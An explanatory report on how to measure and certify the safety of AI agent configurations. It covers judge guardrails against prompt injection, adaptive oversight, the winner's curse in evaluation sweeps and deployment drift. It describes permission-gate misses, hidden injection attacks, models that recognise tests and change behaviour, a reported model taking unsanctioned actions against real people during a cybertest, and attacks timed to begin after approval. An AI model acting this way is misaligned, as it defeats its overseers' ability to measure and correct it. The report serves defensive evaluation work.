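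In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for guardrails in which a language model reads a text and decides whether to block it. They looked for prompts that let through as many harmless texts as possible while keeping the share of missed attacks below a limit, with a 10% chance of error. Their first method, CPS, generates 20 prompts from training data, then tests them on separate certification data using learn-then-test with Bonferroni's correction. Their second, CRISP, rewrites prompts over 20 rounds, using the certification results to decide which prompts to improve.

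CRISP keeps its guarantee by restricting the information that the search gets from the certification data. It first uses the training data to calculate an upper bound on a prompt's miss rate. If that bound is above the limit, the prompt fails and CRISP doesn't use the certification data. Otherwise, it checks whether the certification data support the training bound. If they do, the search gets only confirmation that the check succeeded. If they don't, the search gets a rounded estimate and uses up part of a fixed allowance. The search stops when the allowance runs out.

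They tested both methods on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. The tests covered twelve combinations of two judge models, two datasets and limits of 10%, 20% and 30%. CRISP certified a prompt in all twelve, but CPS certified none in four of them. Small samples made certification harder. One dataset had only 149 attacks for certification, so with 20 prompts and a 10% limit, CPS could certify a prompt only if it missed at most 5 attacks (3.4%).

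CRISP's prompts were not always better when both methods succeeded. With GPT-4o mini as the judge and a 10% limit on the larger dataset, BIPIA, the CPS prompt missed 6% of attacks and let through 84% of harmless texts. The CRISP prompt missed only 2% of attacks but let through just 58% of harmless texts.

To check the guarantee, Jawad and colleagues repeated CRISP on 50 random splits of BIPIA. With a 20% limit, it certified a prompt in 49 splits, and all 49 prompts met the limit on test data. With a 30% limit, it certified a prompt in all 50 splits, and all 50 met the limit. The average miss rates were 9% and 15% respectively, so the method was considerably more conservative than necessary.

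The guarantee covers one attempt per attack. In a separate test with 30 attacks, an attacker could try up to 100 variants of each. A CRISP prompt certified at 10% let through at most 7% of the attacks, while prompts from two ordinary optimisers let through 80%. This is encouraging, but 7% is only two of the 30 attacks, and no theorem supports the result.

### Adjusting caution while the agent works

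Learn-then-test fixes a configuration before deployment. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, instead adjust one setting continuously while the agent works. The agent proposes several actions, and weaker models rate each one. The system subtracts a penalty from an action's usefulness if its ratings differ from those of a safe fallback action. A caution weight *λ* determines the size of the penalty, and after each action the system updates it:

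new *λ* = old *λ* + *η*(*ℓ* − *α*).

Here *ℓ* is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it was not, *α* is the target harm rate, and *η* is the step size. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.3, a harmful action raises the weight by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes nineteen harmless actions to offset one harmful one. Too many harms raise the weight, and once it is high enough the system always chooses the fallback, so the long-run harm rate can't stay above the target.

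This guarantee holds for any sequence of tasks, even one that an adversary chooses. After *t* actions, the harm rate exceeds the target by at most a constant divided by *t*. The guarantee requires that the system find out after each action whether the action was harmful, and that the fallback be harmless.

In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 software issues. The most thorough patch had a 50% chance of carrying instructions to insert a vulnerability, and the most basic patch was the fallback. Ten copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated each patch.

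| Rule for choosing the patch | Vulnerable patches chosen | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most basic | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The harm rates follow the targets closely, but the ratings seem to have helped very little. A system that ignored them and chose the thorough patch for a random 9% of issues and the basic patch for the rest would choose vulnerable patches about 5% of the time. It would solve about 13.5% of issues, compared with 14.3% for the method, a difference of two or three issues out of 300. The update rule can keep the harm rate near its target even with poor overseers, so reaching the target is not evidence that the overseers can recognise a vulnerability.

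The method did better on *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a text game in which some choices break ethical rules. Over ten games of 100 steps each, targets of 5%, 10% and 15% gave violation rates of 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%, compared with 21.5% without oversight. At the 15% target, the agent's average reward was 55.5, about the same as the 54.0 it earned without oversight. The 6.2% rate at the 5% target is consistent with the guarantee, which allows the rate to exceed the target while the number of actions is small.

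A drawback of this kind of target for a safety limit is that the system becomes less cautious after every harmless action, so it tends to use up the harm it is allowed. Overman and Bayati also say the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The company could use it to control small, reversible mistakes, but not to find out how much caution prevents the deletion of a production database.

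## Why the best configuration in a sweep looks safer than it is

Learn-then-test limits the chance of approving an unsafe configuration, but it doesn't correct the measured harm rate of the configuration that the evaluator picks. That rate is usually too low. Suppose sixteen configurations all have a true harm rate of 10%, and the evaluator runs each of them 50 times. On average, the lowest of the sixteen measured rates will be about 3.3%.

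### The size of the bias

The lowest of the sixteen counts of harmful runs is at least 1 only if every configuration has a harmful run. Each configuration has one with probability 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, so all sixteen do with probability (1 − 0.9⁵⁰)¹⁶, or 0.92. The same calculation gives 0.58 for a lowest count of at least 2, 0.15 for at least 3 and 0.01 for at least 4. The average lowest count is the sum of these probabilities, 1.66, or 3.3% of 50 runs.

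The table gives the average measured harm rate of the best configuration when all of them have a true rate of 10%.

| Configurations | 50 runs of each | 200 runs of each | 800 runs of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.6% | 8.8% | 9.4% |
| 4 | 5.8% | 7.9% | 8.9% |
| 8 | 4.4% | 7.1% | 8.5% |
| 16 | 3.3% | 6.4% | 8.2% |
| 64 | 1.7% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The bias is approximately *κ* times the standard error of one measured rate, where *κ* is the average value of the largest of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution and *K* is the number of configurations. *κ* is 0.56 for two configurations, 1.03 for four, 1.77 for sixteen and 2.34 for 64. The bias therefore grows slowly as the evaluator adds configurations, and halving it takes four times as many runs. For sixteen configurations with 50 runs each, this approximation predicts 2.5% instead of 3.3%, because the counts are small and can't fall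 below zero.

Real configurations usually differ in safety, which reduces the bias. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a general formula. If the true rates have a standard deviation of *s*, and each measured rate has a standard error of *e*, then

average overstatement = *κ* × *e*²/√(*s*² + *e*²).

With sixteen configurations and 50 runs each, *e* is 4.2 points. The overstatement is 7.5 points if *s* is zero, 5.3 if *s* equals *e*, and 3.4 if *s* is twice *e*. It shrinks as *s* grows because real differences account for more of the top configuration's lead. The formula assumes that both the true rates and the noise are normally distributed.

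Hu and Tang studied language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the best rewrite's lead over the average rewrite was real, depending on the model and task. By the end of their main experiment, scores on the reused 16 questions were 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 fresh ones. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. They did not test agents, but their formula predicts a larger bias when random behaviour adds noise to the scores.

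The bias distorts the reported safety of the chosen configuration more than it harms the choice itself. If all sixteen configurations are equally safe, for example, the company loses nothing by picking any of them. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compares ways of analysing experiments that pick the best of several treatments. It recommends using uncorrected averages to choose a treatment and, in many cases, applying a correction when estimating how good that treatment is.

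### One sweep repeated on ten seeds

Liu's experiment with agent components is a small example of the bias. Liu first ran all 32 combinations with one random seed (the number that starts a program's random draws), then repeated some of them with ten seeds. The table shows the six combinations that Liu lists as leading on the first seed.

| Components | First seed | Average of ten seeds | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
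| Tools | 0.284 | 0.233 | 0.051 |
| Tools, reasoning, reflection | 0.271 | 0.220 | 0.051 |
| Planning, tools, reasoning, reflection | 0.254 | 0.170 | 0.084 |
| Tools, reasoning | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.002 |
| Tools, reflection | 0.212 | 0.193 | 0.019 |
| All five | 0.210 | 0.177 | 0.033 |

The top three configurations fell by 0.062 on average and the bottom three by 0.018. The ten seeds appear to include the first one, which makes the falls look smaller. Using only the other nine seeds, the falls would be 0.069 and 0.020.

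Even the bottom three had scored well enough to make the list, so their scores were likely to fall somewhat. By contrast, two combinations that scored low on the first seed rose. Tools with memory went from 0.180 to 0.227, and planning, tools and reasoning went from 0.147 to 0.181. Andrews, Bowen and colleagues (2022) report in *Inference for Losers* that league tables have the same problem, with estimates that are too high at the top and too low at the bottom.

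Tools alone stayed in first place, so its lead was not all luck. But the combination in third place on the first seed had the lowest ten-seed average of the eleven that Liu reports. Liu also repeated the main comparison, between tools alone and all five components, without the first seed. The p-value rose from 0.023 to 0.046.

### Lucky runs, lucky tasks and a lenient scorer

More runs would have corrected Liu's ranking if its errors had come only from random variation in behaviour. But a configuration can also rank safest because it happens to suit the test tasks or because the scorer misses the kind of harm it causes.

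Suppose each of the sixteen configurations always causes harm on a tenth of all possible tasks and never on the rest, and that the harmful tenth differs between configurations. In a sweep of 50 tasks, the configuration with the lowest measured harm rate would show a rate of 3.3% on average. Running each task a thousand times instead of once wouldn't change this, because repeating a task always gives the same result. The evaluator would need new tasks to find the true rate of 10%.

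New tasks don't help if the scorer misses more harm in one configuration than in the others. Suppose one of sixteen configurations leads the agent to write its commands into a script before running them. The scorer misses half of the harmful actions in scripts but only a tenth of the others, and it never flags a harmless action. If the true harm rate is 10% for every configuration, the one with scripts would show a rate of 5% and the other fifteen would show 9%. Running more tasks would make the evaluator more likely to choose the configuration with scripts.

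| Remedy | Corrects for lucky runs | Corrects for lucky tasks | Corrects for the scorer's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| More runs of the same tasks | yes | no | no |
| Fresh tasks, same scorer | yes | yes | no |
| Fresh tasks, labelled by people | yes | yes | mostly |

### Confirmation runs

The simplest remedy is to do confirmation runs of the chosen configuration on fresh tasks. Because those tasks played no part in the choice, the measured harm rate is as likely to be too high as too low.

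Hu and Tang tested a small version of this check. They scored the first and last instructions of each loop on 64 questions that the loop had never used, which increased the number of evaluations by about a tenth. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error was still as large as a typical gain, so a small confirmation set can be unbiased but too imprecise to be useful.

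The main drawback of holding back runs for confirmation is that they can't be used to choose the configuration. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) measured this loss in *Inference on Winners*, using simulations based on JOBSTART, a trial of job training at 13 sites in the United States. Using only half of the data to choose the best site, and the other half to measure it, reduced the average benefit of the chosen site by more than 25%.

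JOBSTART also shows that a disappointing confirmation can have other causes. The best site raised earnings by more than $6,500 per person over two years. When the government tried to copy its programme at 12 other sites, earnings were $1,135 lower than without the programme, a difference that could be due to chance. Andrews and colleagues corrected the original estimate for the winner's curse and found that it hardly changed, so selection alone could not explain the disappointment. The new sites had different participants and a stronger job market, and most did not follow the original programme closely.

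### Repeated splitting

An evaluator who can't set aside a single large confirmation set might split the data many times instead. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such method, SIREN, for prompts and programs that developers have tuned on a benchmark. SIREN starts with a fixed shortlist of candidates and a pool of questions that the tuning did not use. It divides the pool into two halves, uses one half to give each candidate a weight, and calculates the weighted average score on the other half. It does this ten times and averages the results. Its interval accounts for noise in the weights as well as in the scores.

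The test of SIREN covered 176 cases, combining two subjects (mathematics and law), eleven models, two tuning methods and four budgets. The usual practice of reporting the winner's score on the whole pool gave estimates 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value on average, depending on the subject and tuning method. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points. In 109 of the 176 cases, the usual practice gave the right answer about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt, while SIREN did so in 167.

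However, this comparison judged both methods against the performance of SIREN's own weighted rule, not that of the winning prompt. When the researchers used fresh data to compare each method with the quantity it was meant to estimate, the average errors were almost equal, at 0.22 points for the usual practice and 0.24 for SIREN. Both were right about tuning in 165 cases.

The weights explain much of the difference. SIREN makes each weight proportional to *e* raised to the candidate's score, and scores in these experiments were between 0 and 1. For two configurations that avoid harm in 98% and 90% of runs, the weights would be 52% and 48%. The result would be close to the average of the two, although the company would deploy only the safer one. The evaluator can make the weights favour the best candidate more strongly, but this makes the interval less reliable when the candidates are nearly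 tied.

SIREN also needs results for every candidate on the whole pool. Running all sixteen configurations on the company's 240 confirmation tasks would cost $19,200, compared with $1,200 for the winner alone.

### Shrinkage and conditional intervals

Other remedies correct the winner's result without new runs. Shrinkage moves each measured rate towards the average, and partial pooling is one form of it. A quick version needs only the spread of the measured rates. In the company's sweep, the sixteen rates have a standard deviation of 4.3 points, and noise alone would give 3.1. Subtracting the noise variance from the measured variance leaves a true standard deviation of about 3.0 points, so true differences between configurations account for about 47% of the measured variance. The configuration with no harmful runs is 6.4 points below the average, but the evaluator can expect only 47% of that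 lead to remain in new runs. This gives an estimated harm rate of 3.3%, close to the 3.2% from partial pooling.

Shrinkage can't correct for luck that all the candidates share, such as an easy set of tasks. In Hu and Tang's experiments with 16 questions, it removed most of the average bias but left errors between −8.5 and +5.8 points in individual settings. Shrinkage also depends on the assumed distribution of true rates. Andrews and colleagues simulated a similar method for ranking neighbourhoods. The share of its 95% intervals that contained the true value ranged from 1% to just over 80% across cities, and was lower on average where a normal distribution fitted worse.

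Conditional inference accounts for the configuration having been selected for its low measured harm rate. Suppose the winner's measured harm rate is 4%, with a standard error of 2 points, and the runner-up's is 5%. The winner would not have won if it had measured above 5%. The method therefore uses a normal distribution cut off at 5%, and finds the true harm rates for which a measurement of 4% would be unsurprising under that distribution.

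| Runner-up's measured rate | Corrected estimate for the winner | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.1% | 16% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 7.4% |
| No correction | 4.0% | 7.3% |

The conditional method makes almost no correction to a clear winner, but it gives a narrow winner an upper limit too high to be useful. Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid method, which limits the width of the interval when there is a near tie. In their study of neighbourhoods in 50 areas of the United States, the average interval was 1.1 percentile points wide without a correction, 3.6 with the hybrid method and 21.5 with the conditional method. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shortens the conditional intervals by adding some randomness to the selection. All of these methods assume that the estimates are roughly normally distributed, so they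 don't suit a configuration with no harmful runs in 60.

No correction is best in every case. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, the uncorrected estimate had the least bias when one treatment was much better than the others. When the treatments were similar, cross-fitting had the least bias. In cross-fitting, the analyst chooses the best treatment on one part of the data, measures its effect on another, then swaps the parts and averages the results.

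### Reusing the same test tasks

The bias can keep growing if the evaluator adjusts a configuration, scores it on the same tasks and adjusts it again. Machine learning competitions have the same problem when entrants submit repeatedly to a public leaderboard. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a leaderboard that limits what entrants can learn from each score. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a fixed margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best, so the entrant can't tell whether a small change helped.

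The worst-case error of an ordinary leaderboard that reports exact scores grows with the square root of the number of submissions. With the Ladder, it grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of that number. On real entries to a Kaggle competition, the two leaderboards' results did not differ significantly. The Ladder was much more accurate when Blum and Hardt deliberately tried to exploit the scores.

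The guarantee needs far more tasks than most agent evaluations have. With a margin of 5 points and sixteen submissions, Blum and Hardt's formula requires about 32,000 tasks to ensure, with 95% probability, that the best score is within 10 points of the truth. The formula covers the worst case, so the Ladder may work well with fewer tasks, but the formula gives no useful guarantee for the company's 240 tasks. Reusable holdouts are a related approach that also restricts the information each query releases. With only 240 tasks, the evaluator should test one configuration and write new tasks if it fails.

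### Plateaus and peaks

If several similar configurations do well, the best of them is less likely to be a fluke. A low harm rate at an alert threshold of 50 is more credible if the rates at 45 and 55 are also low. For settings without a numerical order, the evaluator can look at configurations that differ from the best one in only one setting.

Two configurations in the company's sweep each had 1 harmful run in 60 (1.7%). The first used the lenient threshold, the large model and no caution, with all escalated actions read. Its four neighbours had 21 harmful runs in 240 (8.8%), so its low rate is isolated. The second used the strict threshold, the large model and the caution, also with all escalated actions read. Its neighbours had only 12 harmful runs in 240 (5%).

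Choosing a configuration on a plateau also protects against small changes made after the sweep. Liu reworded the agent's prompts in three ways without changing their meaning and compared the rankings of six configurations. The correlations between the rankings were only 0.14 to 0.49, although the configuration with tools alone beat the one with all five components under every wording. An evaluator could rely on that broad finding but not on the exact order. An evaluator who prefers plateaus may, however, reject a combination that works, but only when all its parts are present.

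### When the bias is conservative

The winner's curse can make a company less likely to replace its current configuration with a more harmful one. Suppose the current configuration has a true harm rate of 5% but won an earlier sweep with a measured rate of 2%. The company now tests an update on the same tasks and compares it with the stored results. An update with a true rate of 4% will probably look worse than the current configuration, even though it is better. An update with a true rate above 5% is even less likely to pass.

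*When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) turns this into a test for updates to language models. The evaluator reuses the current model's stored results and runs only the updated model, so a budget of 256 evaluations covers 256 questions instead of 128. Chen and Li prove that the test has at most a 5% chance of approving an update that is no better than the current model. The proof requires independent questions, the same right-or-wrong scoring in both rounds, and a plan for the update that does not depend on the earlier results. An update designed to fix failures on those same questions could score better on them than on new ones, so the proof would not cover it.

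In the experiments, selection made the current model look 1.3 to 3.3 points better than it was and the updates' gains look 1.1 to 1.8 points too small. The extra comparisons could outweigh this disadvantage. In 112 earlier cases, all with updates that improved accuracy on test data, the method approved 99 updates, while a test on fresh questions approved 86. In two later experiments that also included harmful updates, neither method was clearly more accurate.

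This protection applies only to decisions about replacing the winner. It doesn't help the company show that the winner meets a safety limit, because the luck that made the winner look safer also makes it more likely to be approved.

### The company's winner

The plan for the running example is to choose the configuration with the highest completion rate among those with an estimated harm rate below 5%. It doesn't specify which estimate to use. The evaluator chooses the partially pooled estimates and records that decision before looking at the completion rates. The table shows the six configurations that qualify and one that would have qualified on its measured harm rate. The completion rates are invented.

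| Configuration | Harmful runs out of 60 | Pooled harm rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient, all read, large model, no caution | 1 | 6.1% | 90% |
| **Strict, a quarter read, small model, caution** | 0 | 3.2% | 87% |
| Strict, a quarter read, large model, caution | 2 | 3.8% | 82% |
| Strict, all read, small model, no caution | 2 | 3.7% | 80% |
| Strict, all read, large model, no caution | 1 | 2.7% | 78% |
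| Strict, all read, small model, caution | 5 | 4.2% | 75% |
| Strict, all read, large model, caution | 1 | 1.7% | 73% |

Selecting by measured rate would have picked the lenient configuration in the first row. If its true harm rate were 6.1%, it would have had about a 1% chance of passing the confirmation test.

The evaluator instead sends the configuration in bold to confirmation. It has about a 35% chance of passing if its true harm rate is 3.2%, and a 79% chance if the rate is 2%. The engineers find harm in 5 of the 240 fresh runs, or 2.1%. The plan allowed 6, so the configuration passes. The exact 95% upper limit on its harm rate is 4.3%. The six review sessions had 1, 0, 2, 1, 0 and 1 harmful runs, which shows no sign of harms clustering by session.

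The sweep had recorded no harm in 60 runs, but a configuration with a true harm rate of 2.1% would produce that result 28% of the time. The completion rate also fell, from 87% in the sweep to 81% in the confirmation runs. The evaluator had picked the highest of six completion rates, so the 87% was probably an overestimate.

The evaluator can now write: "On tempting coding tasks like those in our test set, the agent took a harmful action in 5 of 240 fresh runs (2.1%) with the chosen configuration. The 95% upper confidence limit is 4.3%, which is below our safety limit of 5%. The agent completed 81% of the tasks."

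The evaluator can't claim that this is the safest of the sixteen configurations, because the confirmation runs tested only one. Those runs also don't measure how much safer it is than the starting configuration, which ran earlier and on other tasks. The evaluator could have measured that difference by spending another $1,200 to run the starting configuration on the same 240 tasks, in alternating sessions with the winner.

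## Whether the chosen configuration stays safe in deployment

In the company's confirmation runs, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate was 4.3%. That limit applies to one set of tempting tasks, one version of the agent and its gate, and the people who reviewed those six sessions. All of these can change in deployment, and the limit does not account for such changes.

### A different mix of tasks

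Suppose 80 of the 240 confirmation tasks involved a database and accounted for 4 of the 5 harmful runs. The harm rate was then 5% on database tasks and 0.625% on the other 160. If database work makes up 60% of the tempting tasks that engineers give the agent, the expected rate is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 0.625%, or about 3.3%. The upper limit rises to roughly 5.7%, which is above the safety limit. If database work makes up 10%, the expected rate is 1.1%. The evaluator can do this reweighting only for types of task that were in the test, and only if the company knows its own mix of tasks.

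Claude Code's auto mode shows how much the choice of test cases can matter. Anthropic measured its 17% miss rate on 52 real actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The set could not include dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the gate may also be more likely to miss such actions. Anthropic measured the 0.4% false alarm rate on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees, so the interval is only 0.3% to 0.5%.

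*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts. Each made the user's goal clear but left the exact target, scope or level of risk unclear. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the gate missed 81.0% of the dangerous ones. The table compares this miss rate with Anthropic's figures, including one from its study of paid testers.

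| Dangerous actions tested | Number | Missed by the gate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% | 4% to 7% |
| Commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 | 11% | 9% to 13% |
| Real actions that someone noticed | 52 | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| Actions following ambiguous prompts | 142 | 81% | 74% to 87% |

The last two intervals are far from overlapping, but both miss rates could be right. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to workload and don't describe it as a contradiction.

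Part of the difference comes from the ambiguity. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the gate had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. Ambiguous prompts test that inference, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* had warned at launch that risky actions might get through when the user's intent was unclear. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested this explanation on recorded actions from three products. Adding a statement of what the user had authorised reduced the miss rates from 67–92% to 8–26%.

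The two tests also counted different actions. Auto mode allows some categories of action without judging them, and 36.8% of the actions in the stress test fell into those categories. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, BestHub's summary of the paper, reports that the gate missed 115 of 142 dangerous actions, or 81%. Combined with the published rates, these counts imply that the gate never judged 51 of the dangerous actions and wrongly allowed 64 of the 91 it did judge, or 70%. The 81% figure matters to a user who wants to know what the whole product stops, and the 70% figure to an engineer trying to improve the gate's judgement. The labels differ as well, since the stress test relied mainly on a language model to label actions, with people checking.

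The miss rate for a particular user depends on how many of the dangerous actions in their work follow ambiguous requests. If a quarter did, and the two rates applied exactly, the gate would miss 0.75 × 17% + 0.25 × 81% = 33% of the dangerous actions. The harm rate also depends on how often the agent attempts something dangerous. With one attempt in every 1,000 sessions, a miss rate of 33% means about 3 harmful sessions in 10,000.

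### People who adapt to the oversight

In its study of 1,053 testers, described earlier, Anthropic also ran auto mode on the commands the testers saw. Auto mode blocked 937 and the testers blocked 143. Auto mode blocked 800 that a tester approved and allowed only 6 that a tester blocked, so it almost certainly did better on those commands.

It is less certain how far the result extends. The study used only clearly dangerous commands, so it doesn't cover the ambiguous cases where the gate does worst. The testers also had less at stake than working engineers, and they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what.

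Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This comparison is closer to deployment than the tester study, but users chose their own mode, and flagged sessions are not typical. For example, if the systems flagged 1% of all manually approved sessions and 3% of all auto mode sessions, the rates among all sessions would be at least 0.063% and 0.072%, and auto mode's advantage could disappear.

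Users also relax oversight once they have to work under it. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. An evaluator who had tested manual approval with every prompt in place would have tested a configuration that many users no longer had.

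The same could happen at the company. If work piles up and the person reads only a tenth of the escalated actions in full instead of a quarter, the company is using a configuration that nobody has tested. It should log the share the person actually reads in full and compare it with the setting.

Attackers adapt deliberately. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, no attack hidden in web pages or other content succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The evaluation covered 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The upper limit on the success rate is 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent, but 4.1% if attempts within a scenario always gave the same result. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, and neither limit accounts for an attacker who could practise against the current system and might do better.

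### New versions

A product can change many times between evaluation and use. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) checked its contents against version 2.1.246 in late August and version 2.1.322 in mid-November. Two versions of a model can also be in use under the same name at the same time. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), ChatGPT used a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol while Codex still used the July version.

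A newer model can improve one measured rate for a bad reason. *Explicit authorization scope* sent Claude Code's recorded permission requests to a stronger checking model, Claude Opus 5.5. Misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but false alarms on 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134. The new model refused to answer any of the 197 second-stage requests, and Claude Code blocks an action when its checker gives no verdict. An evaluator who measured only misses would have recommended the upgrade, even though it blocked 60% of the authorised actions.

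Other changes make little difference. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 on 45 tasks with a year-old release of Claude Code. The agent completed 34, within one task of its results with the current release, and only the cost changed noticeably. But the experiment measured task completion rather than harm, so an evaluator could not use it to justify skipping a safety test.

### Models that recognise a test

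An agent may behave differently if it recognises that it is in a test. Suppose the company's agent recognised 60% of the confirmation tasks as tests and never caused harm in them. Its harm rate on the other 40% would then be 2.1%/0.4, or about 5.2%. If the agent recognised nothing as a test in deployment, its harm rate would be above the limit, even though every run and label was correct.

A model can also behave worse when it thinks it is being tested. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity test of Claude Mythos 5 with open internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation.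 The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues therefore advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour on the grounds that the model seemed to think it was in a simulation.

The 9 in 43 was measured without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally available models, so it is not a deployment rate either. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes the conditions as deliberately permissive, which is appropriate for testing what a model can do.

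Good results from newer models are harder to interpret. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that newer models attacked less often in the replayed scenario, but that their output more often included statements that they were in a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether better training or recognition of the test explains the improvement. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as its predecessor on most alignment tests but showed more signs of recognising that it was in an evaluation, according to system card passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). An unchanged score is weaker evidence of safety if the model has become better at recognising the test.

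In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

Evaluators can search transcripts for the agent's remarks about being tested and report the harm rate with and without those runs. This misses runs where the agent recognizes the test but doesn't say so. Building test tasks from real work, with the dangerous part in an isolated copy of the company's systems, should give the agent fewer clues that it is being tested.

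### Behaviour that changes after approval

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, calculates the worst case. An adversary who can interfere with an agent, for example by altering the tool responses it reads, does nothing until the evaluator approves the agent and then starts to attack. Let *p* be the harm rate without the attack, *v* the rate during it, and *H* the number of runs after approval that nobody inspects. If an unattacked agent has at least a probability *q* of approval, the expected number of extra harmful runs is at least

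*H* × (*v* − *p*) × *q*.

For the company, a configuration with a true harm rate of 2% had a 79% chance of passing. If an attack raised the rate to 50% after deployment, 1,000 uninspected runs would include an average of 1,000 × (0.50 − 0.02) × 0.79 = 379 extra harmful runs. A stricter test would reduce this number only by also approving fewer safe configurations, because the attack's effect is absent during the test.

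The theorem requires an adversary that leaves everything the evaluator sees exactly as it would be without an attack, learns of the approval, and keeps its access afterwards. It also requires the approval to be permanent. It doesn't show that such an adversary exists. The company's confirmation test still has at most about a 4% chance of passing a configuration whose harm rate is 5% or more during the test, but this guarantee doesn't cover different behaviour later.

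Singh also tried the attack on a language model agent doing simulated banking tasks. The agent started from 48 assessment histories, all ending in approval, and continued each one once with the attack and once without. It broke a security rule in 96 of 192 tasks with the attack and in none of 191 without it. In another experiment, a language model told to cause violations had to estimate, from unreliable clues, the probability that approval had happened. Its estimates averaged 7% before approval and 74% after. Singh gave these attackers their goal and access, so the experiments show that the timing is feasible but don't show that agents adopt it by themselves.

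Continued monitoring removes one of the conditions. Singh's monitor accumulates evidence by multiplication after each task, much like the e-values described earlier, and permanently stops the agent when the evidence of an excessive violation rate is strong enough. It reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 planned tasks, even though the attacker knew the rule and could see the current evidence. Nearly three-quarters of that reduction came from the agent doing fewer tasks, an average of 12.21 of the 24. The monitor never raised an alarm in 48 deployments without an attack. It can act only after harm has occurred, so it offers little protection against a single catastrophic action.

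### Re-testing and monitoring

The evaluator can learn about some of these changes before deployment by treating tasks and versions as factors in the sweep. Ji and colleagues' prompts, for example, crossed four types of task with four levels of specificity, four levels of potential damage and two levels of risk. According to BestHub, false alarms rose from 9.2% at low risk to 34.8% at high risk, a difference that a single average would have hidden. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) similarly varies 69 families of tasks, including by whether an action affects a contained development system or a shared production one.

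To compare model versions, the company can run the confirmed configuration with the old and new models on the same 240 tasks, in alternating sessions, for $2,400. The comparison is fair as long as nobody has used those tasks to adjust either version. A full re-test makes sense after any change to the model, the gate, the agent's instructions or the reviewers' duties.

Repeating the 240-run test after every software release would be too expensive. Claude Code's version number rose by 76 in the eleven weeks between the handbook's two checks, and 76 re-tests would cost $91,200. A smaller check of 60 runs costs $300. If the company investigates whenever 4 or more of those runs are harmful, it will catch a rise in the harm rate from 2% to 10% about 86% of the time, with a 3% chance of a false alarm if the rate is still 2%. It would catch a rise to 5% only 35% of the time, so passing the smaller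 check is not enough to show that the harm rate is still below 5%.

Re-tests also need cases that weren't used to make the change. After Apollo Research found attacks that auto mode missed, Anthropic strengthened the gate, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The stronger gate caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. Re-testing only the earlier failures would not have revealed these new misses.

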